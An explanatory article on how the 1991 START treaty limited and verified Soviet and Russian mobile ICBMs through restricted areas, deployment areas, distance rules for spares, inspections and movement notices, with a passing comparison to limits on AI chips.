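# Tracking mobile ICBM launchers through movement notifications and restricted deployment areas

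## Why road-mobile missiles were hard to count

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile with a range of more than 5,500 km. From the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of treaties to limit their long-range nuclear forces. At first nearly all their ICBMs stood in silos, which are easy to count. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union began to put some of its ICBMs on heavy trucks and on trains. These mobile missiles became the hardest items to account for in the talks that led to the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). START limited where each side could base the trucks and the reasons they could leave, and required the owner to report some of their movements. Limiting AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, poses a related problem, but the chips are far smaller and more numerous than missiles.

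### Silos, trucks and satellites

A silo is a reinforced shaft in the ground that holds and launches one missile. It takes a long time to dig and never moves, so a satellite can photograph the same silo for decades. The agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s relied on this, limiting launchers without trying to count the missiles themselves. *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, explained that the number of silos was a reasonable guide to the number of missiles ready to fire, since each launcher was a large hole in a known place. Each side counted the other's silos from outside, using its own satellites, aircraft, radars and antennas, which the treaties call national technical means.

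A road-mobile launcher is a heavy vehicle that carries one ICBM, raises it upright and fires it. Sharper satellite pictures do little to help count these launchers. In 1989 a Soviet general told a military newspaper that satellites could already resolve details of 20 to 30 cm, which is more than enough to recognise a missile truck in the open. But the truck may be under trees or in a shed when the satellite passes. And pictures of a truck on one road on Monday and a truck on another on Tuesday may show two launchers or the same one twice.

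Analysts therefore counted fixed structures instead. The CIA's *Soviet Mobile Missile Summary*, a declassified report on the SS-20, a shorter-range Soviet missile also carried by truck, estimated the size of the force from its buildings. It listed 30 bases, 24 of them finished or nearly so, and projected from past construction that they would eventually hold 273 single-bay garages. Counting garages is less reliable than counting silos, because a silo is itself the launcher, whereas a garage only houses one and may be empty, and a launcher can operate for a while without its garage.

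Mobile missiles also made storage matter more. They travel in sealed canisters that need little equipment around them, so a spare missile in a warehouse is closer to being usable than a spare for a silo. START therefore divided launchers and missiles into deployed and non-deployed classes. Deployed launchers counted against the main limits, and under the counting rule in the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *START Treaty* (1994), each counted as holding one missile even when empty. Separate rules covered non-deployed launchers and missiles, meaning those in storage, repair, training, testing or transit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), American analysts worried that the Soviet Union might stockpile hidden non-deployed missiles and use them to reload its launchers during a war, or add them quickly to the force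 after leaving the treaty.

US intelligence assessments made before the Senate voted on START show how much harder mobile missiles were to count than silo missiles. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992) that the agencies could count deployed silo missiles with "virtual certainty". They believed they could monitor deployed mobile ICBMs "adequately", but their ability to monitor non-deployed mobile ICBMs was "questionable". The Director of Central Intelligence could neither confirm nor refute the Soviet figures for missiles in storage, and judged only that Moscow had not kept a hidden stock of several hundred or more.

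### Surviving and being counted

The Soviet Union built mobile missiles so that some of its missiles would survive an American attack. A staff paper in the files of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet defence official, sets out the reasoning. The paper, titled *Справка по ракетным комплексам мобильного базирования* ("A note on mobile missile systems"), is undated, but Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, places it around 1990, possibly as early as 1988. He translated and discussed it in *A note on mobile missiles* (2021).

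American missiles were becoming more accurate and powerful, which threatened anything in a fixed location. The document therefore called for mobile launchers that could retaliate after Soviet forces had absorbed an attack. By its calculations, mobile missiles would then carry out 90 percent of the tasks of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the service that operated Soviet ICBMs. If commanders instead fired while the attack was still under way, silo missiles would carry out more than 70 percent of the tasks. Mobile missiles had the larger role after an attack because they moved constantly and the enemy could not be certain where they were.

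On an ordinary day, only about a fifth of the mobile regiments were on patrol or at field positions. The rest stood ready at their bases, and all were to leave in a crisis. The drafters estimated that the force could hit up to 80 targets after surviving an attack. Podvig suggests they assumed that only the missiles on patrol would survive, perhaps one train carrying three missiles with ten warheads each and about 50 single-warhead trucks, for a total of 80 warheads. If Podvig is right, Soviet planners were relying for much of their deterrent on about 50 trucks whose locations the United States did not know.

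They did not think hiding the launchers would work forever. They believed American satellites could recognise mobile launchers on the ground every one to four days, and proposed longer patrols, less predictable routes and electronic countermeasures in response. They warned that relying on mobile missiles alone would be risky after 2000.

The rules in START had to deal with a conflict between hiding launchers and counting them. A launcher survives an attack only if the attacker does not know its position, but the other side can check a limit on launchers only if it can count them. The satellites that would look for surplus launchers would also look for targets. American officials acknowledged this among themselves. In 1989 Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to President George H. W. Bush, sent the president a set of staff papers on arms control, published as *Note From the President's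 Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*. One reason the papers gave for a low ceiling on Soviet mobile warheads was to limit the number of "relocatable targets" that American forces would have to cover.

Technically, the simplest way to count mobile missiles would have been to attach a sensor to each one and track it. Amy Woolf, of the Congressional Research Service, rejects this option in her chapter of Podvig's *Exploring Options for Missile Verification* (2022) because sensors that tracked the missiles in peacetime might also guide an attack on them in war. The Office of Technology Assessment had thought that inspectors might one day be able to read an electronic tag from the air or from space without endangering the launcher, but this was a hope for later research, and neither government was willing to risk its retaliatory force on it in 1991.

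A treaty was possible because counting launchers does not require knowing where each one is. An attacker needs a position that is at most hours old, but someone checking a total can use information that is days old. If inspectors arrive at a base with little warning and find the nine launchers declared there, they learn something about the size of the force but almost nothing about where those launchers will be next week.

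Photographs and inspections of a base show only the launchers present at the time, so they cannot establish the total by themselves. The Office of Technology Assessment described a way to exploit this that specialists called "hot bunking". If a base has nine garages and nine declared launchers, but the owner secretly has twelve, crews can rotate them so that three are always out in the forest and every photograph and visit shows nine. To detect this, the other side must either know which launchers are supposed to be away or be able to tell one launcher from another. The office proposed requiring notice before a launcher left its base and tagging launchers so that inspectors could check them repeatedly at short notice, though each measure would require the owner to give up a little secrecy.

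American planners considering a mobile missile of their own also faced the problem that limits meant to help monitoring could leave launchers more vulnerable. According to the 1989 papers, the intelligence agencies believed that monitoring would improve if no more than about 10 percent of launchers could be outside their small peacetime areas at once. One US basing plan might have needed to allow 30 percent outside. Some officials doubted that any fixed percentage would protect the force in the future, and others pointed out that launchers confined to small areas might survive only by dashing out on warning of an attack.

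### The ban the United States wanted

One way out of the conflict was to have no mobile ICBMs. A protocol to the 1979 SALT II treaty banned the deployment of mobile ICBM launchers, but the treaty never entered into force, and the protocol would have lapsed at the end of 1981 anyway. The Soviet Union went on to deploy the SS-25, a road-mobile missile with a single warhead, which the Soviets called Topol. American officials reported signs of its deployment in late 1984. In October 1985, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said publicly that it was operational and described garages with sliding roofs, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*. The rail-mobile SS-24, with ten warheads, followed in the same period.

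Weeks later, on the eve of the Geneva summit between Reagan and Gorbachev, the United States proposed to ban mobile ICBMs. Time's *Reagan Makes a New Offer* attributed the clause to Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary who wanted a tougher offer, and noted that the ban would also cover the Midgetman, a small single-warhead missile that the United States planned to put on trucks. The Pentagon had never much wanted the Midgetman, but the proposal was still an abrupt change of policy. Two years earlier, a presidential commission under Scowcroft had recommended that both sides move towards small, single-warhead mobile missiles, which it thought would be less tempting to attack, and the administration had accepted the advice. The Los Angeles Times's *One-Upmanship on Missiles?* regretted the change but conceded that the ban had some appeal, since the Soviets had mobile ICBMs and the Americans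 did not.

A 1988 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times challenged the administration on how anyone would verify a ban on mobile missiles if they were so hard to see. It argued that officials should decide whether these missiles made nuclear deterrence more stable before considering how easy they would be to check.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, had already partly answered the question about verification. It banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, including the SS-20, and gave each side three years to destroy its stock. Until a missile was destroyed, its owner had to keep it in a deployment area or support site listed in the treaty, unless it was in transit between two such places. The owner reported movements and gave at least 30 days' notice of each destruction, so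 that the other side knew where to point its satellites. Inspectors could visit a listed site with less than 24 hours' warning, and once notice arrived, the staff could not move any missile or launcher in or out. Inspectors had no right to visit unlisted sites.

Woolf's chapter in the Podvig volume explains that these fairly modest rules were sufficient because the ban was total. After the three years, any such missile anywhere was a violation, so nobody had to keep a tally of new production or work out whether a given missile was permitted. The Office of Technology Assessment applied the same reasoning to mobile ICBMs, noting that under a ban there would be no lawful garages, crews or repair shops through which a hidden missile could pass unnoticed. This only partly answers the critics' question. One sighting is enough to prove cheating under a ban, but a missile in an unlisted warehouse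 is as hard to find as it would be under a ceiling.

### From a ban to a ceiling

The United States kept its demand for a ban on mobile ICBMs for about four years, partly for bargaining reasons. Ronald Lehman, the chief US negotiator on strategic arms, had advised Reagan in *Memorandum From the Chief Negotiator on Strategic Offensive Arms (Lehman)* that dropping the ban would give Moscow an unearned concession. He suggested that the negotiators keep proposing the ban while exploring how the Soviets planned to address American concerns about verification.

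Dick Cheney, defence secretary under Bush, made a similar case in a memorandum attached to Scowcroft's note. He argued that if Washington allowed mobile missiles too early, it would lose its leverage over how to verify them. He also argued that Congress would be more willing to fund an American mobile missile if the administration refused to sign a treaty that left the Soviets with a monopoly. He also thought the Senate would never approve a treaty that permitted a Soviet mobile force whose size nobody could verify.

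By now the administration wanted mobile missiles itself, but Congress had not yet funded them. *The Case for Mobile ICBMs*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in early 1988, described the plan to put the large Peacekeeper missile on rail cars and the Midgetman on hardened trucks. Silos had become vulnerable, which was also why the Soviets had turned to mobile missiles. On 19 September 1989 Secretary of State James Baker announced that the United States would drop its demand for a ban on mobile missiles once Congress had funded a mobile missile, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Not Dragging Feet but Is Cautious on New Arms Pact*, which noted that the demand had long stood in the way of a treaty. The Senate had adopted the administration's plan unchanged, but the House coalition that had backed both missiles had fallen apart, and negotiators from the two chambers spent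 most of September arguing over the plan, according to *The ICBM Problem Rolls On* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The negotiators still moved on to numerical limits. The Soviets had proposed a ceiling of 1,600 warheads on mobile ICBMs, while American officials had discussed an opening figure of 800 to 1,000. By July 1990 the two sides had settled on 1,100.

### What START limited, and for whom

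The United States and the Soviet Union signed START on 31 July 1991. The Soviet Union broke up before the treaty took effect, and in May 1992 Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took over its obligations. START entered into force in 1994 and expired on 5 December 2009, and a simpler treaty, New START, replaced it in 2011. The State Department's *START Treaty* gives START's central limits as 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads on each side. No more than 4,900 of those warheads could be on ballistic missiles, and no more than 1,100 on mobile ICBMs.

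The ceiling on mobile missiles was set in warheads, but checking it meant counting launchers, because START assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile and counted each deployed launcher as one missile. A side could have filled its allowance with 1,100 SS-25s or with 110 SS-24s. The Soviet force was well below that. The Kataev paper lists 243 road-mobile launchers and 24 on rails, which makes 483 warheads. (It gives the total number of launchers as 257, but its own figures add up to 267.) An unclassified American tally for January 1990 had a roughly similar 240 mobile ICBMs, though the uncertain date of the Soviet paper rules out a close comparison. START also allowed each side 250 non-deployed missiles and 110 non-deployed launchers of mobile types. These limits capped the number of reloads or quick additions a side could lawfully have, but could not show how many it held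 in violation of the treaty.

The rules on bases, movements and notices formally applied equally to both sides, but the United States never deployed a mobile ICBM, and Russia was the only party that had any when START took effect. Russia came to depend on them more as its forces shrank. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians and Their Nukes* (1997) put Russia's force at roughly 760 ICBMs, of which 53 percent were mobile and therefore subject to these rules. The United States accepted a token share of the burden by classing the Peacekeeper as a mobile type, which gave Soviet inspectors the right to monitor the gates of a factory in Utah.

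START's rules may not have burdened Russia much. Podvig compared them with the routines in the Kataev paper and concluded that they barely changed Soviet practice. The Soviets already kept their launchers at a few permanent bases and sent out only about a fifth of them at a time.

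## Restricted areas and deployment areas

The Soviet Union already kept its launchers at a few permanent bases, and Article VI of START made this practice an obligation. Each deployed road-mobile launcher had to be based in a restricted area of at most 5 square km, inside a deployment area of up to 125,000 square km where it could move around and hide. The treaty text published by the State Department covers both zones in three short paragraphs. Most of the clauses block a particular way of hiding a surplus launcher or justifying its presence.

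### The restricted area

Each side could base its deployed road-mobile launchers only in restricted areas of no more than five square km each. Without a size limit, a government could have declared an entire forest as the base for a few launchers, and the other side would have had to search the forest to count them. Five square km, equal to a square a little over 2.2 km on a side, is small enough for analysts to check every building in satellite pictures and for inspectors to cover in one visit.

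No more than ten launchers could be "based or located" in one restricted area. Without the words "or located", the owner could have explained an eleventh launcher as one based elsewhere. Within that limit, each side declared an exact number of launchers for each area, and inspectors compared that number with what they found.

The ban on overlapping restricted areas ruled out a similar excuse. If two areas had shared ground and inspectors had found twelve launchers in one, the inspected country could have claimed that two belonged to the other area, then made the opposite claim to the next inspection team.

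A restricted area could hold only one type of missile. START counted warheads by missile type, so mistaking a launcher's type would have meant miscounting warheads. Ten launchers for a single-warhead missile counted as ten warheads. If three of them had secretly held a missile with three warheads, the true figure would have been 16. The SS-25 was the only road-mobile type in service when the two sides signed, so the one-type rule was a precaution in case others followed. A related rule required the launchers of any new type to be "distinguishable" from existing ones. Under the State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, the treaty's annex of definitions, this meant that the differences had to be visible to satellites or, failing that, to inspectors.

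Paragraph 2 of Article VI barred the permanent garages in a restricted area from having room for more launchers than the owner had declared there. Because the limit applied to capacity, the owner could not build nine long garages and park two launchers in each. The rule also made the CIA's method of estimating launcher numbers from garages more reliable, because garage space beyond the declared number was now a violation even if empty.

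The shelter rule could not prevent "hot bunking" by itself. It only left the surplus launchers without a lawful garage, so they would have had to stay in the forest or in an undeclared building.

### The deployment area

Every restricted area had to lie inside a deployment area, where launchers made their routine trips and practised dispersing. A deployment area of the maximum size would be slightly smaller than England. A launcher could leave the deployment area only to relocate to another listed site or as part of an operational dispersal, which was a departure for real military reasons.

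Deployment areas could not overlap, and each could contain only one base for road-mobile missiles. The annex defined a base as one maintenance facility together with one or more restricted areas. Article VI did not cap the number of restricted areas at a base, so a base with four full restricted areas could have had 40 launchers. Because each deployment area had only one base, any launcher on its roads belonged to a known base and counted toward that base's declared total. If two bases had shared an area, the owner could have attributed a surplus launcher to whichever base was short of one at the time. The rule did not require either side to change its plans, since neither had intended to put two bases in one area.

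Each government knew the boundaries of the other's restricted areas and deployment areas. The State Department's *Notification Protocol* required a notice of a change in treaty data to include the geographic coordinates of any facility or deployment area that the change concerned. The public did not get this information. The two governments exchanged coordinates and site diagrams under a separate agreement, and neither could publish them without the other's consent.

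Article VI limited the size of these zones but did not prescribe a shape, so a long strip would have been as lawful as a circle. Circles are the easiest way to get a sense of the scale. The radius of a circle is the square root of its area divided by pi. That gives about 1.3 km for the largest restricted area and about 200 km for the largest deployment area. A launcher that starts at the centre and drives in a straight line at 40 km/h leaves the small circle in two minutes and reaches the edge of the large one in about five hours. In the meantime, the ground on which it might be grows with the square of the time:

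| Hours since the launcher left the centre | Furthest distance it could have gone | Ground where it might be | Share of a full-size deployment area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 km | 5,000 sq km | 4% |
| 2 | 80 km | 20,100 sq km | 16% |
| 3 | 120 km | 45,200 sq km | 36% |
| 4 | 160 km | 80,400 sq km | 64% |
| 5 | 200 km | about 125,000 sq km | all of it |

The distances are upper bounds because roads bend and a heavy missile truck cannot use all of them. Travel time also depends on where the restricted area lies within the circle. From one at the edge, a launcher would need ten hours to reach the far side but could cross the nearest part of the boundary within minutes.

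After about five hours, a sighting no longer narrows the search within the deployment area. According to the Kataev paper, Soviet planners believed that American satellites could recognise their launchers every one to four days. On that estimate, most sightings would be too old to use for targeting by the time of an attack. If ten launchers left a full-size restricted area and spread out evenly across the deployment area, their density would fall from one per 0.5 square km to one per 12,500 square km. The deployment area was large enough to leave the launchers nearly as hard to target as they had been without a treaty.

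Launchers returned to the inner zone, their restricted area, between trips, so inspectors could count the vehicles there and compare the total with the declared number.

The outer boundary also helped with verification. A single photograph of a launcher 300 km from its base was evidence of a violation, much as it was under the INF Treaty's total ban, unless the owner had reported a relocation or begun an operational dispersal. Ten full-size deployment areas would have covered 1.25 million square km, less than 6 percent of Soviet territory, so over most of the country the rule came close to a ban. The boundary made a launcher hidden in a Siberian shed no easier to find, but if someone did find it, the owner could not explain it as routine training.

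### Why trains had different boundaries

START applied the same idea of a home zone to missiles on trains, but limited the zone's exits because a train can leave only where there is track. A road launcher, by contrast, can drive off in any direction, and even a circular restricted area of 5 square km has a perimeter of about 8 km. Each rail garrison could have at most two exits, with no more than two sets of tracks through each, and no piece of track inside could be more than 20 km by rail from an exit. Each side could have at most seven garrisons, with up to five parking sites in each.

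The limit on shelters was also looser for trains than for road launchers. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, a train shelter could be big enough for several trains, provided that it contained only one. A road-launcher shelter with such spare room would have violated the treaty. Trains also had no deployment area. START capped the share of trains that could be out on routine movements at once but did not restrict their routes.

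A boundary that depends on exits requires an accurate map of the tracks. American officials had questions about the garrison at Bershet', where some rail spurs were missing from the site diagram. They dropped the matter after reaching an understanding about where the spurs were, according to the State Department's *Supplemental Documents* (2002).

### Keeping spares at a distance

Article IV listed the kinds of place where non-deployed launchers and missiles could be, because spares kept beside deployed launchers would have made a count of the launchers in a restricted area less informative. Spare launchers could be at a base's maintenance facility, at factories, at repair, storage, loading and training sites, at places for converting or destroying them, at test and space-launch ranges, or in transit. The list for spare missiles was similar. Restricted areas were on neither list, so any launcher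 that inspectors found in one had to count as deployed, even if the owner claimed it was an empty spare.

The nearest lawful place for spares was the base's own maintenance facility, which could hold at most two non-deployed missiles and two non-deployed launchers for each missile type at the base, even if the base had 40 deployed launchers. The owner had to store the missiles apart from the launchers.

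Training equipment could also have served as cover. Each side could keep up to 40 working launchers at training sites, but these launchers could carry only dummy missiles and could not leave the site with one on board. Full-scale mock launchers, which could not fire anything, had to differ from real ones in ways visible to satellites, so if a satellite photographed what looked like a real launcher on a forest road, the owner could not claim it was a mock-up.

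Storage and repair sites needed a different kind of rule, because an army has many buildings that could hold a missile but never do. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* explains that the owner chose which of these sites to declare, and that undeclared sites could not hold treaty-limited items. Even one missile at an undeclared site was therefore a violation, although the other side still had to find it. Each side could have at most 50 storage and repair facilities for missiles. Without this cap, a side could have declared hundreds of depots and spread the inspectors' fixed quota of visits very thin. The cap was generous, since neither side had more than ten such facilities in September 1990.

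Russia moved some new launchers from the factory to an undeclared "break-in" area more than 60 miles away without reporting that they had left. Under START, a mobile launcher became subject to the treaty's limits when it first left the factory. In 2005 the United States called the practice a continuing violation. Breaking in a new truck may be innocent, but an undeclared launcher outside the factory could also be the start of a hidden reserve.

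The treaty also kept spares at a distance. Factories, repair shops and depots for a given type of missile had to be at least 100 km from any deployment area for road-mobile launchers of that type, and from depots for the launchers themselves. For launcher factories, repair shops and depots, the 100 km was measured from the base, not from the edge of the deployment area. A depot of empty launchers could therefore be inside a deployment area if it was at least 100 km from the base, but a depot for their missiles could not.

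These distances were meant to slow reloading. START banned "rapid reload", which for a mobile launcher meant loading a new missile less than four hours after the old one had left the launcher. If a base stood at the centre of a full-size circular deployment area, the nearest depot for its missiles would be at least 300 km away, a drive of seven and a half hours at 40 km/h. The protection was weaker for a launcher at the edge of the area, which could be only 100 km from a depot and reach it in two and a half hours.

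The distance rule also had deliberate gaps. It applied separately to each type of missile, so a depot for a different type could be close to the base. The two sides also exempted two existing Soviet depots, at Khrizolitovyy and Surovatikha, that were less than 100 km from deployment areas for the same type of missile.

START limited transporter-loaders, vehicles that can carry a complete missile and load it directly onto a launcher in the field. Without such limits, these vehicles could have brought fresh missiles to the launchers, and distance would have done little to prevent reloading. Each side could keep two in a deployment area for each type of single-warhead missile based there, six outside deployment areas and test ranges, and 30 in total. START banned them for rail-mobile missiles and for road-mobile missiles with multiple warheads. With two in a deployment area, crews could replace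 a faulty missile occasionally, but reloading dozens of launchers during a war would have been slow.

### Lawful concealment

Article IX of START prohibited concealment that would prevent the other side's satellites from checking compliance. It exempted "cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases and deployment areas", along with shelters that protect weapons from the weather. Mobile missiles are at these bases and deployment areas nearly all the time, so the exemption seems at first to undo the rule.

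The negotiators could hardly have left out the exemption, since a crew on patrol that had to park in the open would have given away its position to American targeting staff. But an owner could also use the exemption to hide an illegal launcher. If it had declared 36 launchers at a base and had 37, the crew of the extra one could put the same nets over it in the same forest. Satellites could not be relied on to reveal that the extra launcher existed, which was the violation.

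In practice, the two sides gave up on counting launchers in deployment areas and relied on counting them in the smaller restricted areas inside. Nets could hide a launcher in the field, but they did not increase the shelter space that START allowed. Each side could also ask the other to open the shelter roofs in a restricted area and make the launchers there visible to the requesting side's satellites. Without restricted areas, START would have allowed concealment everywhere a launcher normally went, and neither side would have had a place to count the other's launchers.

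Article IX still banned concealment, such as draping nets over missiles, at factories and outlying depots, though ordinary weatherproof roofs were allowed anywhere. The ban applied especially to test ranges, where neither side could hide its missiles and mobile launchers or conceal which missile went with which launcher. Foreign analysts learn what a new launcher looks like by observing tests, and without that knowledge the rules that depended on telling types apart would have been much harder to check.

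### Launchers outside their restricted areas

A site's boundary also determined where inspectors could go. In May 1996 the five treaty parties agreed to redraw the boundary of the maintenance facility at the Teykovo base for road-mobile missiles. Land outside the new boundary was no longer open to inspection unless it fell within another inspection site, according to the State Department's *JCIC Joint Statements ("S" Series)* (2002), a collection of such agreements from the treaty's compliance commission. A country able to redraw the boundary alone could have excluded a building it didn't want inspected. When Ukraine removed some land from a site at Pavlograd a year later, it stated that the structures on that land would remain part of another declared facility and open to inspection.

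The most direct test of the restricted-area rule came at two Russian SS-25 bases, where Russia kept some deployed launchers outside their declared restricted areas while those areas were under construction. The United States did not accuse Russia of having more launchers than it had declared. But inspectors could not carry out their usual checks on the launchers and their warheads where Russia was housing them, and Russia could not display the launchers to satellites in the normal way.

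The legal question depended on the meaning of "based", which START never defined. In discussing air bases, the US analysis of the definitions annex took it to mean long-term operation from a permanent facility rather than temporary stationing. On that reading, a launcher that spends a few days in the forest is still based in its restricted area, but one that stays in another building for the length of a construction project has arguably moved its base. The treaty did not say how many days a launcher could stay elsewhere before its base had changed. Russia's position was also weak because Article VI allowed launchers to leave only for routine movements, relocations and dispersals, not for building work. Russia could presumably have declared the temporary housing as new restricted areas, if the housing met the limits on size and shelter space.

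Instead, the two governments agreed on an interim arrangement. American inspectors gained access to the places where the launchers stood, and Russia could again display the launchers to satellites. This restored most of the verification the United States had lost, but did not change its legal judgment. In 2005 the United States concluded that keeping the launchers outside for long periods had amounted to basing them there, in violation of Article VI. By then Russia had moved all of these missiles and launchers away from the two bases and eliminated the restricted areas as treaty facilities, and the United States considered the issue closed.

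## Routine movements, relocations and transits

START allowed a launcher to leave its restricted area only for certain kinds of trip. Apart from dispersals, in which bases sent out many launchers together, there were three: routine movements, in which a launcher went out and came back; relocations, in which a launcher moved with its missile to a different place; and transits, in which a spare missile or an empty launcher moved between sites. The owner had to report relocations before and after they happened, but transits only afterwards. It did not have to report routine movements of road-mobile launchers.

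### Telling the three apart

The annex of definitions published by the State Department distinguishes routine movements, relocations and transits by what moves and where the trip ends. A routine movement is a trip by a deployed launcher with its missile for training, maintenance or testing. It must begin and end at the same restricted area, and the only other declared facility the crew may visit is their own base's maintenance facility. A relocation is a one-way trip by a deployed launcher with its missile to a declared facility. It can start at another declared facility, at any point on a routine movement, or wherever the launcher is when a dispersal ends. A transit is a one-way trip by a non-deployed item, such as a spare missile, an empty launcher or the used canister from a test flight.

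Routine movements could be for "testing", but a trip to a test range was a relocation, even if the launcher was due home a month later, because a range is a declared facility outside the base. Under the treaty text published by the State Department, the owner could keep counting the launcher as deployed while it was at the range, but then it could stay for at most 45 days, and no more than three road-mobile launchers could be there on those terms. Otherwise the owner had to count it as a test launcher, under separate limits.

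A breakdown could also change the category. If a launcher on a training trip developed a fault and drove to its own maintenance facility, the trip was still routine. If it had to go to any other declared site, a relocation began at the spot where it stood. The advance notice included a "point of departure", so the owner would apparently have had to give the other side the disabled launcher's location at least a day before moving it. The wording leaves some doubt, because the duty to give notice covered departures from a restricted area "or other facility", and a launcher stopped in a forest clearing would not be at a facility.

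A new launcher's trip to a base could involve two of the categories. The launcher left the factory empty, so its trip to a loading facility, where crews put missiles onto launchers, was a transit. Under START, it counted as deployed once it left the loading facility, which made the next leg a relocation.

The limits in this table come from the treaty text, and the deadlines for notice come from the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Notifications*.

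| Movement | What moves | Where it may go | Time limit | How many at once | Notice due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine movement by road | Deployed launcher with its missile | Within the deployment area and back to the same restricted area | None | No limit | None |
| Routine movement by rail | Deployed launcher with its missile | Any route, and back to the same garrison | None | 50% of deployed rail-mobile launchers | At least 24 hours before departure and within 24 hours after return |
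| Relocation by road | Deployed launcher with its missile | To a declared facility at any distance | 25 days | 15% of deployed road-mobile launchers or five, whichever is greater | At least 24 hours before departure and within 48 hours after arrival |
| Relocation by rail | Deployed launcher with its missile | To a declared facility at any distance | 25 days | 20% of deployed rail-mobile launchers or five, whichever is greater | At least 24 hours before departure and within 48 hours after arrival |
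| Transit | Spare missile or empty launcher | Between sites at any distance | 30 days | No separate limit | Within 48 hours after completion |

The 15 percent limit applied to a country's whole road-mobile force, not to each base. With the 243 road-mobile launchers in the Kataev paper, the Soviet Union could have relocated 36 at once, even if all of them came from the same base. The alternative limit of five helped countries with small forces, since a country with 20 launchers could otherwise have moved only three at a time.

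The time limits were generous. A crew driving eight hours a day at 40 km/h would cover 8,000 km in 25 days, enough to cross most of the Soviet Union. For a transit, the owner had 30 days to complete the trip and another two to report it, so a spare missile could be gone from its depot for 32 days before the other side was notified. The report had to give the number and type of items, the departure and arrival sites and dates, the mode of transport and, for missiles of mobile types, each missile's serial number.

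### The notice that START did not require

START did not require the owner to give notice when a launcher left its restricted area on an ordinary trip by road. The Office of Technology Assessment had proposed in 1990 that notice be required for every departure, to stop an owner from rotating surplus launchers through its garages.

Section II of the notification protocol lists 17 kinds of movement notice. Two cover routine movements, one for the departure and one for the return, and both apply only to rail-mobile launchers. The omission of road-mobile launchers looks deliberate, because the relocation paragraphs use the broader term "mobile launcher", which includes both road and rail.

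The U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* confirms the gap in notices for road-mobile launchers. This annex, which sets out when governments may publish the contents of notices, numbers 153 kinds of notice, but its entries for routine movements again cover only rail-mobile launchers. The definitions annex covers routine movements by both road and rail but creates no duty to report them. START also had a general rule that the owner must report any change in its declared data within five days. But a launcher on a training trip still belonged to its restricted area, so its absence would not normally have changed the declared figures.

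START's inspection rules fit this reading. When inspectors reached a base, their escort had to tell them the type of any missing item, why it was absent, and how many launchers had not returned to each restricted area. If the owner had been sending notices of routine movements, the inspectors would already have known much of this.

Instead, inspectors could have launchers recalled. Once they named a road-mobile base for a data-update inspection, a short-notice visit to confirm the declared numbers, the owner had 24 hours to return the base's launchers to their restricted areas. That was ample time, since a launcher could cross even a full-size circular deployment area in about ten hours. Launchers were exempt if they were at the maintenance facility, were relocating, or could not return for reasons beyond the owner's control, such as a washed-out bridge. In the last case, the owner had to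 give the launcher's coordinates or take the inspectors to it.

Launchers on routine movements had to return within a day of inspectors naming their base, which made notices of these movements less necessary. An owner could claim that a missing launcher was out training, but only until that deadline. Launchers being relocated did not have to return, which is a good reason for START to have limited their number and required notice of their departure.

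Trains were probably treated differently because they had no deployment area. If a satellite photographed a missile train 2,000 km from its garrison, only a notice could show that the trip was lawful. A road-mobile launcher on a routine movement had to stay in its deployment area, where its presence needed no explanation. Notices of these movements would also have revealed to the other side how many road-mobile launchers were out of their garages on a given day, which would have helped anyone planning an attack.

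START also set no limit on how many road-mobile launchers could be on routine movements at once. In 1989 American officials had discussed keeping all but about 10 percent of launchers inside their small areas. Under the final treaty, the Soviet Union could in principle have sent its whole road-mobile force out for training on the same day, as long as each launcher stayed in its deployment area and came back.

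### A ten-day relocation

Notices went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow with a permanent communications link. The receiving centre had to acknowledge each notice within an hour. The acknowledgement confirmed only that the notice had arrived, and a government that did not understand it could separately request clarification.

Suppose Base A has 36 launchers and Base B has 27, and the owner decides to move three from A to B. The launchers will leave at 06:00 on 10 June and arrive ten days later.

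| Local time | What happens | What the other side learns |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, 05:00 | The owner sends the advance notice, an hour before the deadline | Three launchers with their missiles will leave A for B on 10 June |
| 9 June, by 06:00 | The other side's centre acknowledges receipt | Nothing new |
| 9 June, 11:00 | Mechanics find a fault in one launcher, and the owner corrects the notice | Only two launchers will leave |
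| 10 June, 06:00 | Two launchers leave A | Nothing |
| 11 June | They drive out of A's deployment area | Nothing |
| 14 and 18 June | The owner records their positions | Nothing |
| 19 June | They enter B's deployment area | Nothing |
| 20 June, 06:00 | They arrive at B | Nothing |
| 21 June, 18:00 | The owner reports the completed relocation, 12 hours before the deadline | Both dates, both sites, two serial numbers and the positions on 14 and 18 June |

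The advance notice does little to help anyone follow the launchers. It gives the number of launchers, the starting point, the destination and the departure date. It does not include the departure hour, the route, the expected arrival date or the missiles' serial numbers.

The correction on 9 June falls under a separate rule for changed plans. The owner had to report a change at least 12 hours before the scheduled date, which for a departure on 10 June means by noon on 9 June, and cite the number of the original notice. If the fault had delayed the whole move to 13 June, a correction would still have been enough. A delay to 15 June would have required a new notice at least 24 hours before the new departure, because the date would have changed by more than four days.

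The rule did not cover a launcher that broke down on the day of departure, when it was too late to give 12 hours' warning. The protocol let the owner report a last-minute delay in destroying missiles and launchers up to 12 hours after the scheduled date, but it had no such exception for relocations. The owner could presumably have used the general form for correcting an earlier notice.

Notices needed a rule for dates because the Soviet Union had 11 time zones. Governments had to give times in Greenwich Mean Time and treat a date as the 24-hour period in GMT that matched the local date. If Base A's clocks are seven hours ahead of Greenwich, "10 June" in the notice means the period from 17:00 GMT on 9 June to 17:00 GMT on 10 June.

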